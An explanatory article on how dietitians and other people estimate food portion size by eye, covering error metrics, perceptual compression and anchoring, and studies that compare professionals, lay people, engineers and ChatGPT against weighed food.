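# Estimating quantities by eye: how experts judge portion size, how they learn it, and how they compare with software

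## What it means to estimate a quantity by eye, and how an estimate is scored

Estimating a quantity by eye means putting a number on it by looking, without measuring it. Health workers do this often. Midwives judge how much blood a mother has lost at a birth, cardiologists judge how well the heart pumps from a moving ultrasound picture, and dietitians judge how much food is in a meal. Food is the easiest of these to study because researchers can check the estimate with a kitchen scale.

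A dietitian looks at a plate with a mound of boiled rice, a chicken thigh in sauce and a spoonful of peas, and must estimate how much carbohydrate it holds. She needs to give a figure in grams because the person about to eat the food may have diabetes and may use her estimate to set an insulin dose, a practice dietitians call carbohydrate counting.

### From the plate to the number

She has to identify the food first. The rice is obvious, but the flour that thickened the sauce is not. In *Integration of an Image-Based Dietary Assessment Paradigm into Dietetic Training* (2021), Ho, Chiu and colleagues tested dietetics students in Taipei. They found that 95% of the students left out a batter coating when working from photographs, and 99% left it out with the real food in front of them.

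Next she judges the volume of the rice, including whatever lies under the chicken. Say she settles on 240 ml, about a cupful. She then needs a weight, and the link from volume to weight is density, the number of grams in a millilitre. If cooked rice has a density of about 0.7 g per ml, her mound weighs 168 g. The last step is composition. Cooked white rice is roughly 28% carbohydrate, which gives 47 g. She does the same for the peas and the sauce and adds it all up. For each food, then:

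carbohydrate = volume × density × carbohydrate per gram

Because the dietitian multiplies her estimates together, a volume that is 20% too high makes the carbohydrate 20% too high. If her density is also 20% too low, the two errors nearly cancel, and her carbohydrate estimate is only 4% too low even though she misjudged both the volume and the density of the rice.

Someone who has looked at thousands of plates may skip most of this and judge the rice to be "about 45 grams" at a glance, but her answer still depends on the same things. Some methods do follow the steps explicitly. For *Accuracy of hands v. household measures as portion size estimation aids*, researchers had people measure food with the width of their fingers, calculated its volume using the formula for a box, a cylinder or a triangular prism, and multiplied by a density. Software that works from photographs usually follows the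 same order. According to the review *Current Developments in Digital Quantitative Volume Estimation*, it separates the foods in the image, identifies them, estimates their volumes and then matches those volumes to density and nutrient data.

Density causes more trouble than one might expect. For *Comparison of Nutrient Estimates Based on Food Volume versus Weight*, researchers weighed set volumes of food in a research kitchen and compared the results with weights from the US Department of Agriculture's database. The two differed significantly for 76% of the foods. The density of a single food can also vary. According to the review *Advancements in Using AI for Dietary Assessment Based on Food Images*, the Thai food tables list a 240 ml serving of cooked mung bean sprouts at 78 g (0.325 g per ml) and an 80 ml serving at 34 g (0.425 g per ml). People also heap food above the rims of bowls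 and spoons, so surveys need separate "heaping factors" for each food and utensil, as Joyce, Caswell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital and Technology-Enabled Approaches in Dietary Assessment*.

People sometimes weigh food instead of estimating it by eye, but Shinozaki and Murakami (2022), in *Accuracy of estimates of serving size using digitally displayed food photographs*, note that weighing takes time and a lot of cooperation, and may change what people eat. Often the food is also already gone, or the person estimating it never saw it. O'Hara, Kent and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, surveyed seven dietitians in Ireland and the UK, who said they mostly worked from spoken or written descriptions of meals. Only one of them ever used photographs for this work.

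### The reference value has an error too

Researchers score an estimate by comparing it with a reference value, a weighed or measured quantity treated as the true one. For the weight of food, the reference value is nearly exact. Shinozaki and Murakami had 54 adults serve themselves fourteen foods, weighed each full dish, and subtracted the weight of the empty one. Their scale read in steps of 0.1 g up to 300 g and 0.5 g up to 1,500 g, which are far smaller than the errors people make when they judge portions by eye.

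Researchers rarely measure carbohydrate directly. They weigh the food and look up its carbohydrate content in a food composition table, as O'Hara and colleagues did for their 38 test meals, but tables disagree. Van Puyvelde, Perez-Cornago and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Calculated Nutrient Intakes Using Different Food Composition Databases*, ran the reported diets of 476,768 Europeans through two databases. The American one gave 24 g more carbohydrate a day, a difference of 10.4%. Most of that probably comes from definitions. The American database calculates carbohydrate by subtracting water, protein, fat, ash and alcohol from the total, so its figure includes fibre. The European one adds up the analysed carbohydrate fractions, without fibre.

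Smaller comparisons had similar results. *Food composition database development for between country comparisons* reports that 100 g of stew contained 11.0 g of carbohydrate when calculated with a database adapted for Argentina, and 12.5 g when the same recipe data were used with one adapted for Zimbabwe. *Estimation of Macronutrient Content in Kindergartens Meals* compared table values with chemical analysis and found that they matched for fat but not for protein or carbohydrate.

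A gap of around 10% between a dietitian's carbohydrate figure and the reference may come from the food composition table used to convert weight into carbohydrate. If she trained on one table and a study scores her against another, she will look biased even if she judged the portion perfectly. Comparing food weights is a more direct test of how well she estimates by eye. Studies that report only carbohydrate or calories don't separate her skill from the quality of the database.

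### One dietitian, five plates

Suppose a dietitian estimates the carbohydrate on each of five plates, and the true amounts are known. The error for each plate is her estimate minus the true amount, so a positive error means she guessed too high.

| True value (g) | Estimate (g) | Error (g) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | +8 | +27 |
| 45 | 48 | +3 | +7 |
| 60 | 58 | −2 | −3 |
| 75 | 68 | −7 | −9 |
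| 90 | 78 | −12 | −13 |

Her **bias**, the average of the signed errors, is an excellent −2 g, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average. Her **mean absolute error**, which ignores the signs, is 6.4 g.

**Percentage error** divides each error by the true value, so an error of a given size counts for more on a smaller portion. Her 8 g error on the smallest plate is 27%, while a 7 g error on the 75 g plate is only 9%. Using percentages can also reverse the sign of the bias. Her estimates average 1.5% too high in percentage terms but 2 g too low in grams. Both figures are correct, but grams matter more for insulin because the dose is based on them.

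Many studies also report the **share of estimates within 10%** of the reference value, the cut-off Ho and colleagues used for calling an estimate accurate. Three of her five estimates meet it. The cut-off is a convention. Shinozaki and Murakami note that nobody has established an acceptable accuracy for portion size, and they cite an earlier study that accepted 25%.

**Scatter** is how much her errors vary once the bias is removed. It is usually measured by their standard deviation, here 7.9 g. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, combined bias and scatter into the **limits of agreement**, which are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations. About 95% of differences should fall between these limits, and hers are −17.5 g and +13.5 g. They are the most useful single result for a clinician because they show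 how large an error to expect on the next plate. They are also imprecise in small samples. Bland and Altman's example had 17 people, and its lower limit of −80 litres per minute could plausibly have been anywhere from −114 to −45.

**Correlation** is perfect in this example, exactly 1, because her estimates lie on a straight line. They lie on the wrong line, though. Each extra 15 g of food adds only 10 g to her estimate, so she runs high on small plates and low on large ones. This is compression, a common feature of how people perceive size. The line is

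estimate = 18 + ⅔ × true value

and none of the scores above would tell a reader about it.

**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) is meant to be stricter. It is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, and it usually falls between 0 and 1. One version measures consistency and ignores a constant bias, such as always guessing 10 g too high, while the other measures absolute agreement and counts that bias as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both, since a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign of bias. If the true values count as a second rater, the dietitian's agreement ICC is 0.93, and O'Hara and colleagues class anything from 0.9 up as excellent. Her errors are small compared with the spread of the plates, from 30 to 90 g, so even this score barely reflects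 the compression.

An ICC also depends on who is in the comparison. O'Hara and colleagues calculated theirs among seven dietitians and ChatGPT and did not include weighed values, so it measures how well the raters agree with each other. They could all be wrong even if they agree.

A second dietitian might guess exactly 6.4 g too high on every plate. She would have the same mean absolute error as the first and the same perfect correlation, but her errors would have no scatter, and subtracting 6.4 g would correct her estimates. The first dietitian's estimates can also be corrected, by subtracting 18 g and multiplying by 1.5, but only if someone has found the line that relates them to the true weights.

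### What goes wrong in real studies

The same thing happens with real measurements. Bland and Altman compared two meters for measuring how fast people can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 and the bias only −2.1 litres per minute, yet the limits of agreement ran from −80 to +76, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use. Correlation also rises with the range of the sample. It was 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above, both lower than the overall figure. A study that includes both crackers and banquet plates will therefore get a high correlation even if the estimates are rough. In a later commentary, *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, Altman and Bland observe that doubling every reading from one method would leave the correlation unchanged.

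In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) give the example closest to the five plates. They altered a set of paired measurements so that low values came out too high and high values too low. The correlation was 0.94, and the problem was not obvious from the scatterplot.

A small average error, like a high correlation, doesn't mean that individual estimates are accurate. The adults in Shinozaki and Murakami's study estimated their servings the next day by choosing from photographs, and across all the foods they were off by 8.8% on average. But the average error for a single food ranged from 30% too low for curry sauce to 34% too high for margarine, and only about half of the estimates fell within 25% of the true weight.

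Lombard, Steyn and colleagues (2015), in *Application and interpretation of multiple statistical tests*, reviewed 60 studies that checked food questionnaires against another method. Of these, 57 used correlation and 27 used Bland and Altman's analysis, but none of the 27 discussed whether the limits of agreement were narrow enough to be useful. All 60 declared their questionnaire valid. Lombard and colleagues then ran the full set of tests on data from 47 South African adults. For carbohydrate, the questionnaire was within 1.4% of the comparison method on average, but the correlation was only 0.40 and the error changed with the amount eaten. A researcher could therefore truthfully report a good or a poor result by choosing which test to present.

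Limits of agreement assume that bias and scatter are the same for small and large amounts, which is often untrue for food. In Shinozaki and Murakami's data, the errors spread out as servings grew. When errors grow in proportion to the amount, Bland and Altman advise working with logarithms, which turns the limits into ratios (for instance, 0.80 to 1.27 times the other method). Compression needs a different check. When the food has been weighed, the simplest is to plot each error against the true value and see whether the points slope. For the five plates, they fall by 1 g for every 3 g of food. Bland and Altman recommended plotting against the average of the two methods because neither method in their setting gave the true value. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, a 2022 paper whose full title limits the warning to cases where one method has almost no error, recommends regression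 on the precise method in those cases. Weights from a kitchen scale fit that description well, but carbohydrate values from a table fit it less well.

### Two meanings of calibration

Bland and Altman use *calibration* to mean measuring known quantities with a new method and comparing the results with the true values. The equivalent for a person is scale calibration, which is whether a portion she calls "100 grams" weighs 100 grams. The dietitian with the five plates has poor scale calibration, since she says 78 when the true value is 90 and 38 when it is 30.

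Confidence calibration is how well her stated certainty matches how often she is right. Suppose she says she is 90% certain that each estimate is within 5 g. Only two of the five are, so she is overconfident. If she had said 40%, her confidence would have matched her record, but her estimates would be no better. In practice, five plates are far too few to judge this. A person can have a well-calibrated scale and badly calibrated confidence, or the reverse. She would need practice against weighed food to correct her scale, and a record of how often she was right to correct her confidence.

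### Experts and models

It helps to define "expert" by things a study can check: professional qualification, years of practice, how often the person does the task, and measured accuracy. O'Hara and colleagues recruited seven registered dietitians who estimated the nutritional content of food as part of their work and had an average of 6.9 years of experience. Three of them never estimated carbohydrate in their practice, and none used photographs as often as weekly, so their expertise in dietetics did not include regular practice at judging carbohydrate from photographs.

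Measured accuracy is the best evidence of skill, but a study that picks its experts for their accuracy can't then count that accuracy as a finding. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing people by their qualifications or how often they estimate, and treating accuracy as the result. They can also select people using one set of plates and test them on another.

In these comparisons, a model is any fixed procedure that turns information about a case into an estimate. The finger-width method, with its box and cylinder formulas, is a model. So is the calculation in *Image-Based Prediction of Food Weight and Nutritional Composition in Bowl-Served Meals*, where software estimates a food's volume, multiplies it by a density and looks up the nutrients per 100 g. ChatGPT, a multimodal language model (a general AI system that accepts images as well as text), is also a model. Although the procedure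 is fixed, its answers may vary. A language model can answer differently when it gets the same photograph and question again, whereas a formula gives the same answer every time.

That run-to-run variation affects scoring because, as Bland and Altman point out, a method whose repeated measurements vary widely is bound to agree poorly with any other method. They recommend measuring every subject twice. Repeated estimates can test a person's consistency too. O'Hara and colleagues asked ChatGPT for only one estimate per photograph, so the errors they report include any run-to-run variation.

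## How the size of a portion becomes a number in the mind

The dietitian with the five plates overestimated the small portions and underestimated the large ones. People who judge food by eye often make this error. Researchers have several explanations for it, and each suggests a different way to avoid it.

### Estimates that grow more slowly than the food

Psychologists usually describe compression with a power function:

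estimate = a × size^b

Here *size* is the true quantity, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to a person's estimates. The exponent, b, sets the amount of compression. Doubling the food doubles the estimate if b is 1, but raises it by only about 68% if b is 0.75, because 2^0.75 is about 1.68. The multiplier, a, raises or lowers every estimate by the same percentage. Someone who learns what 100 g of rice looks like may correct a without changing b.

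Researchers find b by plotting the logarithm of the estimates against the logarithm of the true sizes. A power function is a straight line on that plot, and b is its slope. The function is only an approximation, and according to *Time Perception and Depressive Realism*, other formulas fit some kinds of judgment better.

Nailya Ordabayeva and Pierre Chandon, who both study marketing, asked 510 people to estimate the number of chocolate candies in plastic cups. The five cups held 37, 74, 148, 296 and 592 candies. The researchers told some people the smallest count and others the largest, and asked them to estimate the other four. Chandon gives the average estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Why It's So Hard to Reverse Food Supersizing*. The table lists them beside the values of a power function with an exponent of 0.75 that starts from the known count of 37.

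| Candies in the cup | Estimate by people who knew the smallest count | Power function, b = 0.75 | Estimate by people who knew the largest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | (known) | 37 | 36 |
| 74 | 57 | 62 | 74 |
| 148 | 102 | 105 | 163 |
| 296 | 184 | 176 | 346 |
| 592 | 296 | 296 | (known) |

People who knew the smallest count estimated, on average, that the largest cup held exactly half as many candies as it did. A power function with an exponent of 0.75 comes within eight candies of each of their averages. People who knew the largest count were far more accurate. Their worst average was 17% too high, and their exponent was about 0.99, which means almost no compression. If their estimates had followed the 0.75 curve down from the largest cup's 592 candies, they would have put the smallest cup at 74 candies instead of 36.

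The amount of compression depends on where a person starts. Across 4,842 judgments in all their experiments, Chandon and Ordabayeva found that a doubled portion looked 72% larger on average, while a halved one looked 53% of its original size. They attribute the difference to the fact that a shrinking portion has a natural limit, zero, and a growing one has none. To test this, they told some people that the cup could hold at most 629 candies. These people judged the fullest cup at 528, only 11% too low. That fits the explanation, but 629 is so close to the true count of 592 that it nearly reveals the answer, and a cap of 2,000 would have been a harder test.

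The researchers asked cooks and servers at a culinary school near Lyon to judge four sizes of mashed potato, gazpacho and tabbouleh. According to Boston College, where Ordabayeva worked, these professionals were also more sensitive to decreases in portion size than to increases. The difference narrowed when they judged how many times larger or smaller one portion was than another.

Evidence on dietitians is harder to use. Chandon and Brian Wansink tested consumers and dietitians in a much-cited 2007 paper on meal size, but in 2018 Cornell University found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted many of his other papers. It's safer to rely on researchers who worked without him. Vandenbroele, Van Kerckhove and colleagues, in *On the Over-Consumption of Food Portions*, asked 193 Americans to estimate the weight of chocolate in photographs. Participants overestimated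 portions made of small pieces and underestimated portions made of large ones. Devinck, Le Bohec and colleagues (2026), in *The length of a piece of string*, put the exponent for judgments of flat areas at about 0.8, based on research from the 1960s, and note that people judge the length of an unbroken line almost without compression.

Estimates can also grow faster than the portions themselves, which implies an exponent above 1. In *The international food unit*, 36 people compared food with a measuring cup. Their median overestimate rose from 81% for a small portion of chicken to 153% for a large one, and from 94% to 158% for French fries. People using the same cup overestimated rice by 34% to 43%, with no reliable difference between portion sizes. Motivation may matter too. Cornil, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2014), in *The acuity of vice*, found that people track growing portions better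 when they both want a food and think it unhealthy. It would therefore be a mistake to correct a dietitian's estimates of rice with the 0.75 exponent from the candy experiment.

### Adding where one should multiply

The power function describes compression but doesn't explain it. In an article for the Rotterdam School of Management (2014), Ordabayeva attributes compression to people adding the changes in height, width and length instead of multiplying them. If a box of popcorn grows by 26% in every dimension, its volume doubles, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 ≈ 2. Someone who adds the changes gets 26 + 26 + 26 and thinks the box is 78% larger, which is close to the 72% that people report on average.

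If people judge how much a package has grown by adding up the changes in its dimensions, they should be about right when only the height changes and less accurate when several dimensions change. Chandon and Ordabayeva (2009) confirmed this in *Supersize in One Dimension, Downsize in Three Dimensions*. In three laboratory experiments and two field studies, changes in size looked smaller when height, width and length all changed than when only one of them did.

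Adding the percentage changes in height, width and depth would also explain why tall, thin packages look large. If a box is made 64% taller but 32% narrower and 32% shallower, the changes add up to zero, so it should look the same size, even though it holds 24% less. Ordabayeva writes that she and her colleagues used this rule to shrink packages by up to 24% without people noticing any change.

The rule works less well when portions shrink. *Predicting and managing consumers' package size impressions* (2013) uses it to explain why people see reductions accurately, and the arithmetic partly supports that. Halving the volume of a box shrinks each side by about 21%, and adding the three changes gives 62%, which is 12 percentage points off the true 50%. When the box doubles, the error is 22 points. But someone who added would see only 38% of the box left, and people on average saw 53%. They overestimated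 what was left, whereas the rule predicts an underestimate. The zero limit may partly explain this.

Other psychologists have reached a similar view in a different way. *A Ubiquitous Illusion of Volume* (Bennette, Keil and Yousif, 2021) extended to solid objects an earlier finding that people judge the size of a flat shape by the sum of its sides rather than their product. Devinck and colleagues note that other researchers dispute some of this work.

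A person who added all three dimensions would at least take thickness into account. Chandon, Indaburu and Langlois (2026) tested whether people do in *Why Segmented Food Portions Appear Larger*. They showed 750 people photographs of a 69 g chocolate bar with 16 thin squares and a 77 g bar with 15 thicker squares, and asked which held more chocolate. The lighter bar was wrongly picked by 36% of people when the photographs showed the bars' smooth backs, and by 69% when the squares were visible. Photographing the bars at an angle to show their thickness made no significant difference.

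The team then repeated the test outdoors with 242 people, using real chocolate and pads of sticky notes. Holding the products helped people judge the sticky notes but not the chocolate, although Ordabayeva's article had recommended weighing packages by hand. People do take thickness into account, since most chose correctly from the smooth backs, but they seem to overlook it when there are squares to count. A dietitian looking straight down at a lasagne on a plate has the same difficulty, because depth is the dimension she sees least well.

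In another of the 2026 experiments, 786 people judged pizzas, chocolate bars and tortillas, some whole and some in pieces. Every portion was 2.67 times the size of a reference portion. On average, people judged the whole portions to be 2.34 times the size of the reference and the divided ones 2.51 times. Spreading the pieces apart made a portion look larger, and so did having more pieces. Lines that marked a few pieces without separating them had no reliable effect. Because people underestimated the whole portions, cutting the food made their estimates more accurate.

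Slicing bread made people's estimates worse. A sliced loaf that weighed 1.76 times as much as the reference looked 2.79 times as large, while a heavier uncut loaf looked only 2.38 times as large. People offered a £2 bonus for the most accurate answers took a little longer, but their estimates were no better.

### The pull of the usual portion

Compression can also come from what a person expects to see. In 1910 the American psychologist Harry Hollingworth described a **central tendency** in judgment, in which people shown a range of sizes overestimate the small ones and underestimate the large ones. The size they judged correctly was near the middle of the range and moved when he changed the range, which an exponent built into eyesight would not explain.

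The modern explanation is Bayesian, meaning that it treats an estimate as a combination of what a person sees and what she already knows about how common each size is. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × what she sees + (1 − w) × usual portion

w = (spread of portions)² ÷ [(spread of portions)² + (scatter of her eye)²]

The spread of portions is the standard deviation of the servings she meets, and the scatter of her eye is how much her estimates vary when she relies on sight alone. The less reliable her eye, the smaller w is and the more she should rely on the usual portion.

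If servings of rice in a canteen average 180 g with a standard deviation of 40 g, and an observer's estimates by eye also have a standard deviation of 40 g, then w is 0.5 and her best estimate is halfway between what she sees and 180 g. The table compares relying on sight alone with adjusting toward the usual portion. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared error.

| True portion (g) | Average estimate when she leans on the usual (g) | Typical error, sight alone (g) | Typical error, leaning on the usual (g) |
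|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 | 40 | 20 |
| 220 | 200 | 40 | 28 |
| 300 | 240 | 40 | 63 |

Across all the servings in the canteen, leaning on the usual portion cuts her typical error from 40 g to 28 g. This helps on the 11 plates out of 12 where the true portion is within about 69 g of the usual one, but makes her estimates worse on the rest. She estimates a 300 g serving at 240 g on average, and the missing 60 g of rice contains about 17 g of carbohydrate, though her overall score would still look good. She overestimates small servings, judging 100 g to be 140 g on average.

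If she judged volume more precisely, the pull would be weaker. With a scatter of 10 g instead of 40 g, w would rise to 0.94 and she would estimate the 300 g serving at 293 g.

The estimates of the dietitian with the five plates fit this account well. Her line was 18 + ⅔ × true value, which is what she would produce if she gave two-thirds of the weight to what she saw and one-third to a usual 54 g of carbohydrate. But a power function with an exponent of about 0.65 also passes within 1.5 g of all five estimates, so five plates are too few to distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could distinguish them by testing her again with a different range of portions. If the portion size she estimates correctly moves with the range, central tendency is the better explanation.

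Correcting her line afterwards removes the pull, but it also multiplies any random error by 1.5. On an ordinary plate she may be better off without the correction.

Relying on the usual portion works only if the dietitian's idea of it is right for the person in front of her. *Understanding the science of portion control and the art of downsizing* cites American figures showing that a typical burger has grown from 333 to 590 kcal since the 1950s, and French fries from 210 to 610 kcal. It argues that people who keep seeing large portions come to regard them as normal. In British Heart Foundation interviews with 140 consumers, 85% considered a medium pizza one serving rather than two. If a dietitian's sense of a normal serving of rice drifted from 180 g to 250 g, the same formula would give an estimate of 175 g for a 100 g serving.

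The usual value may also depend on how people classify the food. Almiron-Roig, Solis-Trapala and colleagues (2013) found in *Estimating food portions. Influence of unit number, meal type and energy density* that calling a food a meal or a snack changed the estimates of university staff and students. The same people underestimated portions of sugary drinks, pizza and pasta by 30% to 46%.

### Starting numbers and containers

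An **anchor** is a number a person has in mind before estimating, and it pulls the estimate towards itself. The counts in the candy experiment acted as anchors. For the cup of 296 candies, the average estimate was 184 among people who started from 37 and 346 among people who started from 592.

Dietitians also have anchors, such as a standard serving in a food table or the figure a patient has just suggested. The candy results suggest starting from something larger than the portion when possible. For example, a 400 ml bowl that is about two-thirds full of rice contains roughly 270 ml. A dietitian who starts from a tablespoon and multiplies up risks the same kind of error as the people who knew only the smallest count. For much the same reason, Ordabayeva has proposed that restaurants state how much their plates and containers hold.

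A container's shape and orientation can also mislead people about volume. Doubling the drink in a cylindrical glass doubles its depth, but doubling it in a cone-shaped cocktail glass raises the level by only 26%, because the glass widens toward the top. Chandon and Ordabayeva found that people changing the size of a dose poured more into and out of conical containers than cylindrical ones. *Volume Estimation Through Mental Simulation* reports that people judge the same container to be larger when it's upright. The proposed explanation is that they imagine filling it, which is easier when it's upright.

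Height attracts attention in the food itself. In *Right Sizing* (2018), Labbe, Fries and colleagues, all at the food company Nestlé, had 70 American women adjust pictures of ice cream bars until the size looked satisfying for a snack. The women chose an average of 95 ml when the bar was tall and narrow and 106 ml when it was thick. The team also asked 62 children to match piles of gummy candies. The children used an average of 8.3 ordinary candies to match a pile of stretched ones and 7.0 to match the same number of ordinary ones, although all the candies weighed the same.

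Making the candies 30% smaller lowered the average match only from 7.6 to 7.3, because the children mostly went by the number of pieces.

### Judging a meal part by part

Adults, like children, count pieces when they judge a portion. In the chocolate photographs that Vandenbroele and colleagues used, a portion had one to four pieces weighing between 12.5 and 50 g each. The number of pieces strongly predicted people's estimates, but the size of the pieces had no significant effect.

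The same team then showed 123 students 50 g of chocolate, either as one chunk or as four small ones. Students who had first drawn several bags or bottles judged the four pieces at 62 g on average and the single chunk at 36 g. Others had also redrawn each group as one large bag or bottle. This made them think about how big each piece was, which brought both estimates close to the true weight. They judged the four pieces at 52 g and the chunk at 56 g, a difference that was not significant.

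A common piece of advice is to estimate a meal one item at a time and add up the results. Under a power function, this can work very well when the items are close to a size the person judges accurately. Suppose a person's exponent is 0.75 and she is exactly right at 100 g. She would judge a 400 g meal to be 283 g if she took it as a whole, but 400 g if she judged it as four separate 100 g items. If she divided it into eight 50 g items, she would judge each to be about 59.5 g and get a total of 476 g, which is 19% too high.

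Estimating each item on a plate separately can reduce random error. If four equal items each have a scatter of 20%, and the errors are independent, the scatter of the total is 10%. Errors that the items share don't cancel. Someone who thinks a cup is larger than it is will be wrong in the same direction about the rice, the peas and the sauce.

People are also poor at adding up small pieces by eye. Devinck and colleagues asked people to compare an unbroken line with a collection of shorter ones. With cardboard strips, ten pieces had to total 158 mm to look as long as a single 100 mm strip. In the online versions, ten pieces had to total 352 pixels to match a 200-pixel line when people looked for a quarter of a second, and 265 pixels when they had two and a half seconds. The extra time may have helped, but the volunteers were different for each viewing time, and the error was still large.

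In one experiment, 28 people tried to match a 20 cm strand of spaghetti using pieces cut from other strands. With 1 cm pieces, they laid out almost three times the length. When asked to serve a normal portion, they served 23% more by weight if the spaghetti was in 1 cm pieces than if it was in 20 cm strands.

This looks like the opposite of the sliced bread, which seemed larger than it was. Slices spread across a board take up more room, and people judging the overall size of the bread could go by that. The cardboard pieces, however, lay scattered in a small area, where their total length was hard to see, and short pieces of spaghetti pack together in a heap. Chandon and colleagues describe earlier work on drawings of chocolate squares that supports this explanation. Spreading the squares apart raised people's estimates when they judged the total at once, but had no effect when they judged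 one square and multiplied.

It makes sense for a dietitian to estimate the chicken, rice and peas separately, but to judge the peas by the volume of the whole mound. If there are many equal pieces, such as dumplings or slices of bread, she can judge one carefully and count the rest.

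## How accurate experienced estimators are, and whether they know it

Dietitians learn what a standard serving weighs, and many estimate portions as part of their job, but when researchers check their estimates against a scale, most are off by more than 10%. Fatehah, Poh and colleagues tested working nutrition professionals in Malaysia (*Feasibility of Reviewing Digital Food Images for Dietary Assessment among Nutrition Professionals*, 2018). Howes, Boushey and colleagues tested students and interns in the United States and Australia (*Image-Based Dietary Assessment Ability of Dietetics Students and Interns*, 2017). Japur and Diez-Garcia tested students who had already studied the energy content of foods (*Food energy content influences food portion size estimation by nutrition students*, 2010). None of these studies gave participants a training course first.

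| Study | Who judged | What they looked at | Reference value | Accurate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatehah and colleagues | 38 dietitians, nutritionists and researchers, with a median of 12 months in the job | Phone photographs of a lunch on a plate and a lunch in a bowl, each from two angles | Weight of each food, to 1 g | 24% of people for the plate, 32% for the bowl |
| Howes and colleagues | 114 students and interns | Photographs of nine foods | Known weights from standard recipes | 38% of estimates |
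| Japur and Diez-Garcia | 78 students | Real food, arranged as four meals | Weight of each food | 18.5% of estimates |

The Malaysian percentages are shares of people, not of estimates as in the other two studies. Fatehah and colleagues appear to have given each person one overall signed error per meal, so someone who was 40% too high on the chicken and 40% too low on the vegetables could pass as accurate. When they ignored the signs, the average error was 48% for the plate and 44% for the bowl. They compare their 24% and 32% directly with the other two studies' results, which probably makes the Malaysian professionals look too accurate by comparison.

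### Which foods people misjudge

Professionals in the Malaysian study estimated rice and fruit most accurately. The servings of rice weighed 143 g on average, and the estimates averaged 141 g. Fatehah and colleagues attributed this to familiarity, since rice is Malaysia's staple food and appears in most of the food diaries that professionals there see. But the percentage errors for rice had a standard deviation of 54 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, more than a third of the professionals were off by over half the weight of the rice. The average was close because high and low estimates cancelled out, which doesn't help a patient who sees one dietitian.

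Estimates for chicken were biased upward, averaging 83 g for pieces that weighed 50 g on average. The group judged 176 g of drink to be 246 g, and 23 g of raw vegetables to be 13 g. Of the 31 people whose plate came with a sauce, 17 didn't list it. Every photograph included an 8 cm by 5 cm checkered card for scale, but only 9 of the 38 people said it had helped them with the plate.

The American and Australian students did far better on some foods than others. For the banana, 85% of them came within 10% of the true weight, but none came that close for the salad. The bowl held 1.75 cups of leaves and the students tended to answer in half cups, so the nearest answers, 1.5 and 2 cups, were each 14% off. Their average error on the salad was less than 2 kcal. The error on ice cream was more serious, with an average estimate 1.89 times the true weight, which added 94 kcal.

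The students who had real food in front of them did worst, and one likely reason is the units. Japur and Diez-Garcia asked their Brazilian students for grams or millilitres. Howes and colleagues let people choose a unit, and fewer than 14% chose grams for any food. Most answered in cups, tablespoons or fluid ounces, which the researchers converted to grams with a database, so these participants didn't have to convert volume to weight in their heads as the Brazilian students did. The two groups also judged different foods, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the units.

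Students in Japur and Diez-Garcia's study tended to overestimate foods with a lot of energy per gram and underestimate foods with little, and the rank correlation between energy density and the estimates was 0.82. They most often overestimated milk, margarine and sugar, and most often underestimated cauliflower, lettuce, apple and papaya. Compression could explain part of this, since people eat margarine and sugar in small amounts and compression makes small amounts look larger than they are. But students underestimated lettuce, which is also light. A food's reputation for being fattening may also affect how much of it people think they see. Students in a study by Howes and colleagues underestimated peanut butter by 14% on average despite its high energy density, and the researchers suggest this is perhaps because people regard it as healthy.

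### How much better than the public?

A score such as 18.5% or 38% is weak evidence about professional skill without a comparison group. In tests for *Development of food photographs for use with children*, British parents used a photo atlas to estimate what their child had eaten, and 19.2% of their estimates fell within 10% of the weighed amount. The same article cites an American study in which 14.8% of adults' estimates were that close. These figures are in the same range as the nutrition students' scores, but the parents were remembering a meal with the help of photographs, while the students had a meal in front of them.

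Researchers in the Balkans tested nutrition professionals and lay people for *The Development and Validation of Food Atlas for Portion Size Estimation*. They showed both groups portions of 20 foods and asked which picture in an atlas matched each one. A group's estimates for a portion counted as acceptable if its average choice was within 0.7 pictures of the correct one and the choices did not vary too much. The professionals' estimates were acceptable for 29 of the 40 portions and the lay people's for 26, a difference that was not statistically significant. The atlas helped both groups, which left the professionals less room to show an advantage.

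Training in nutrition may make estimates less variable. At the University of Sheffield, the estimates of 25 master's students in nutrition varied less than those of 81 members of the public. But the students judged photographs of meals that researchers had plated, while the public judged food they had just served themselves, and the researchers cautioned that the groups were not directly comparable.

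### Dietitians against engineers

Knowing about food helps less when the task is mainly fitting a shape. The eButton is a wearable camera that photographs what is in front of the wearer every four seconds. To measure a food in a picture, the user chooses one of eleven three-dimensional wire meshes, such as a cylinder, a wedge or half a sphere, lays it over the food on a screen and pulls it until it fits the food's outline. Software then calculates the volume, using the known size of the plate or bowl as a scale.

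The project's researchers compared two dietitians with three engineering students. The dietitians had used the meshes extensively in two earlier studies, while the students had helped program the software but had no training in using it. Both groups measured 17 foods in 150 photographs, half showing a meal as served and half showing leftovers. A third dietitian had measured the true amounts, mostly with standard cups.

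The dietitians overestimated by a median of 18% for food as served and 51% for leftovers, compared with 4% and 14% for the engineers. These are signed errors, so they measure bias and not scatter, but the engineers' estimates also agreed better with the true volumes. For leftovers, the intraclass correlation with the true values was 0.83 for the engineers and 0.60 for the dietitians.

The dietitians' errors mostly cancelled out when the researchers subtracted estimated leftovers from estimated food served to get the amount eaten, and the median estimate was only 5% too low. Suppose a bowl starts with 300 ml of rice and ends with 100 ml. A dietitian with the typical errors would estimate these at 354 ml and 151 ml, and the difference, 203 ml, is close to the true 200 ml. The errors cancel only when both estimates are too high or both are too low, and individual estimates of the amount eaten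 were still rough.

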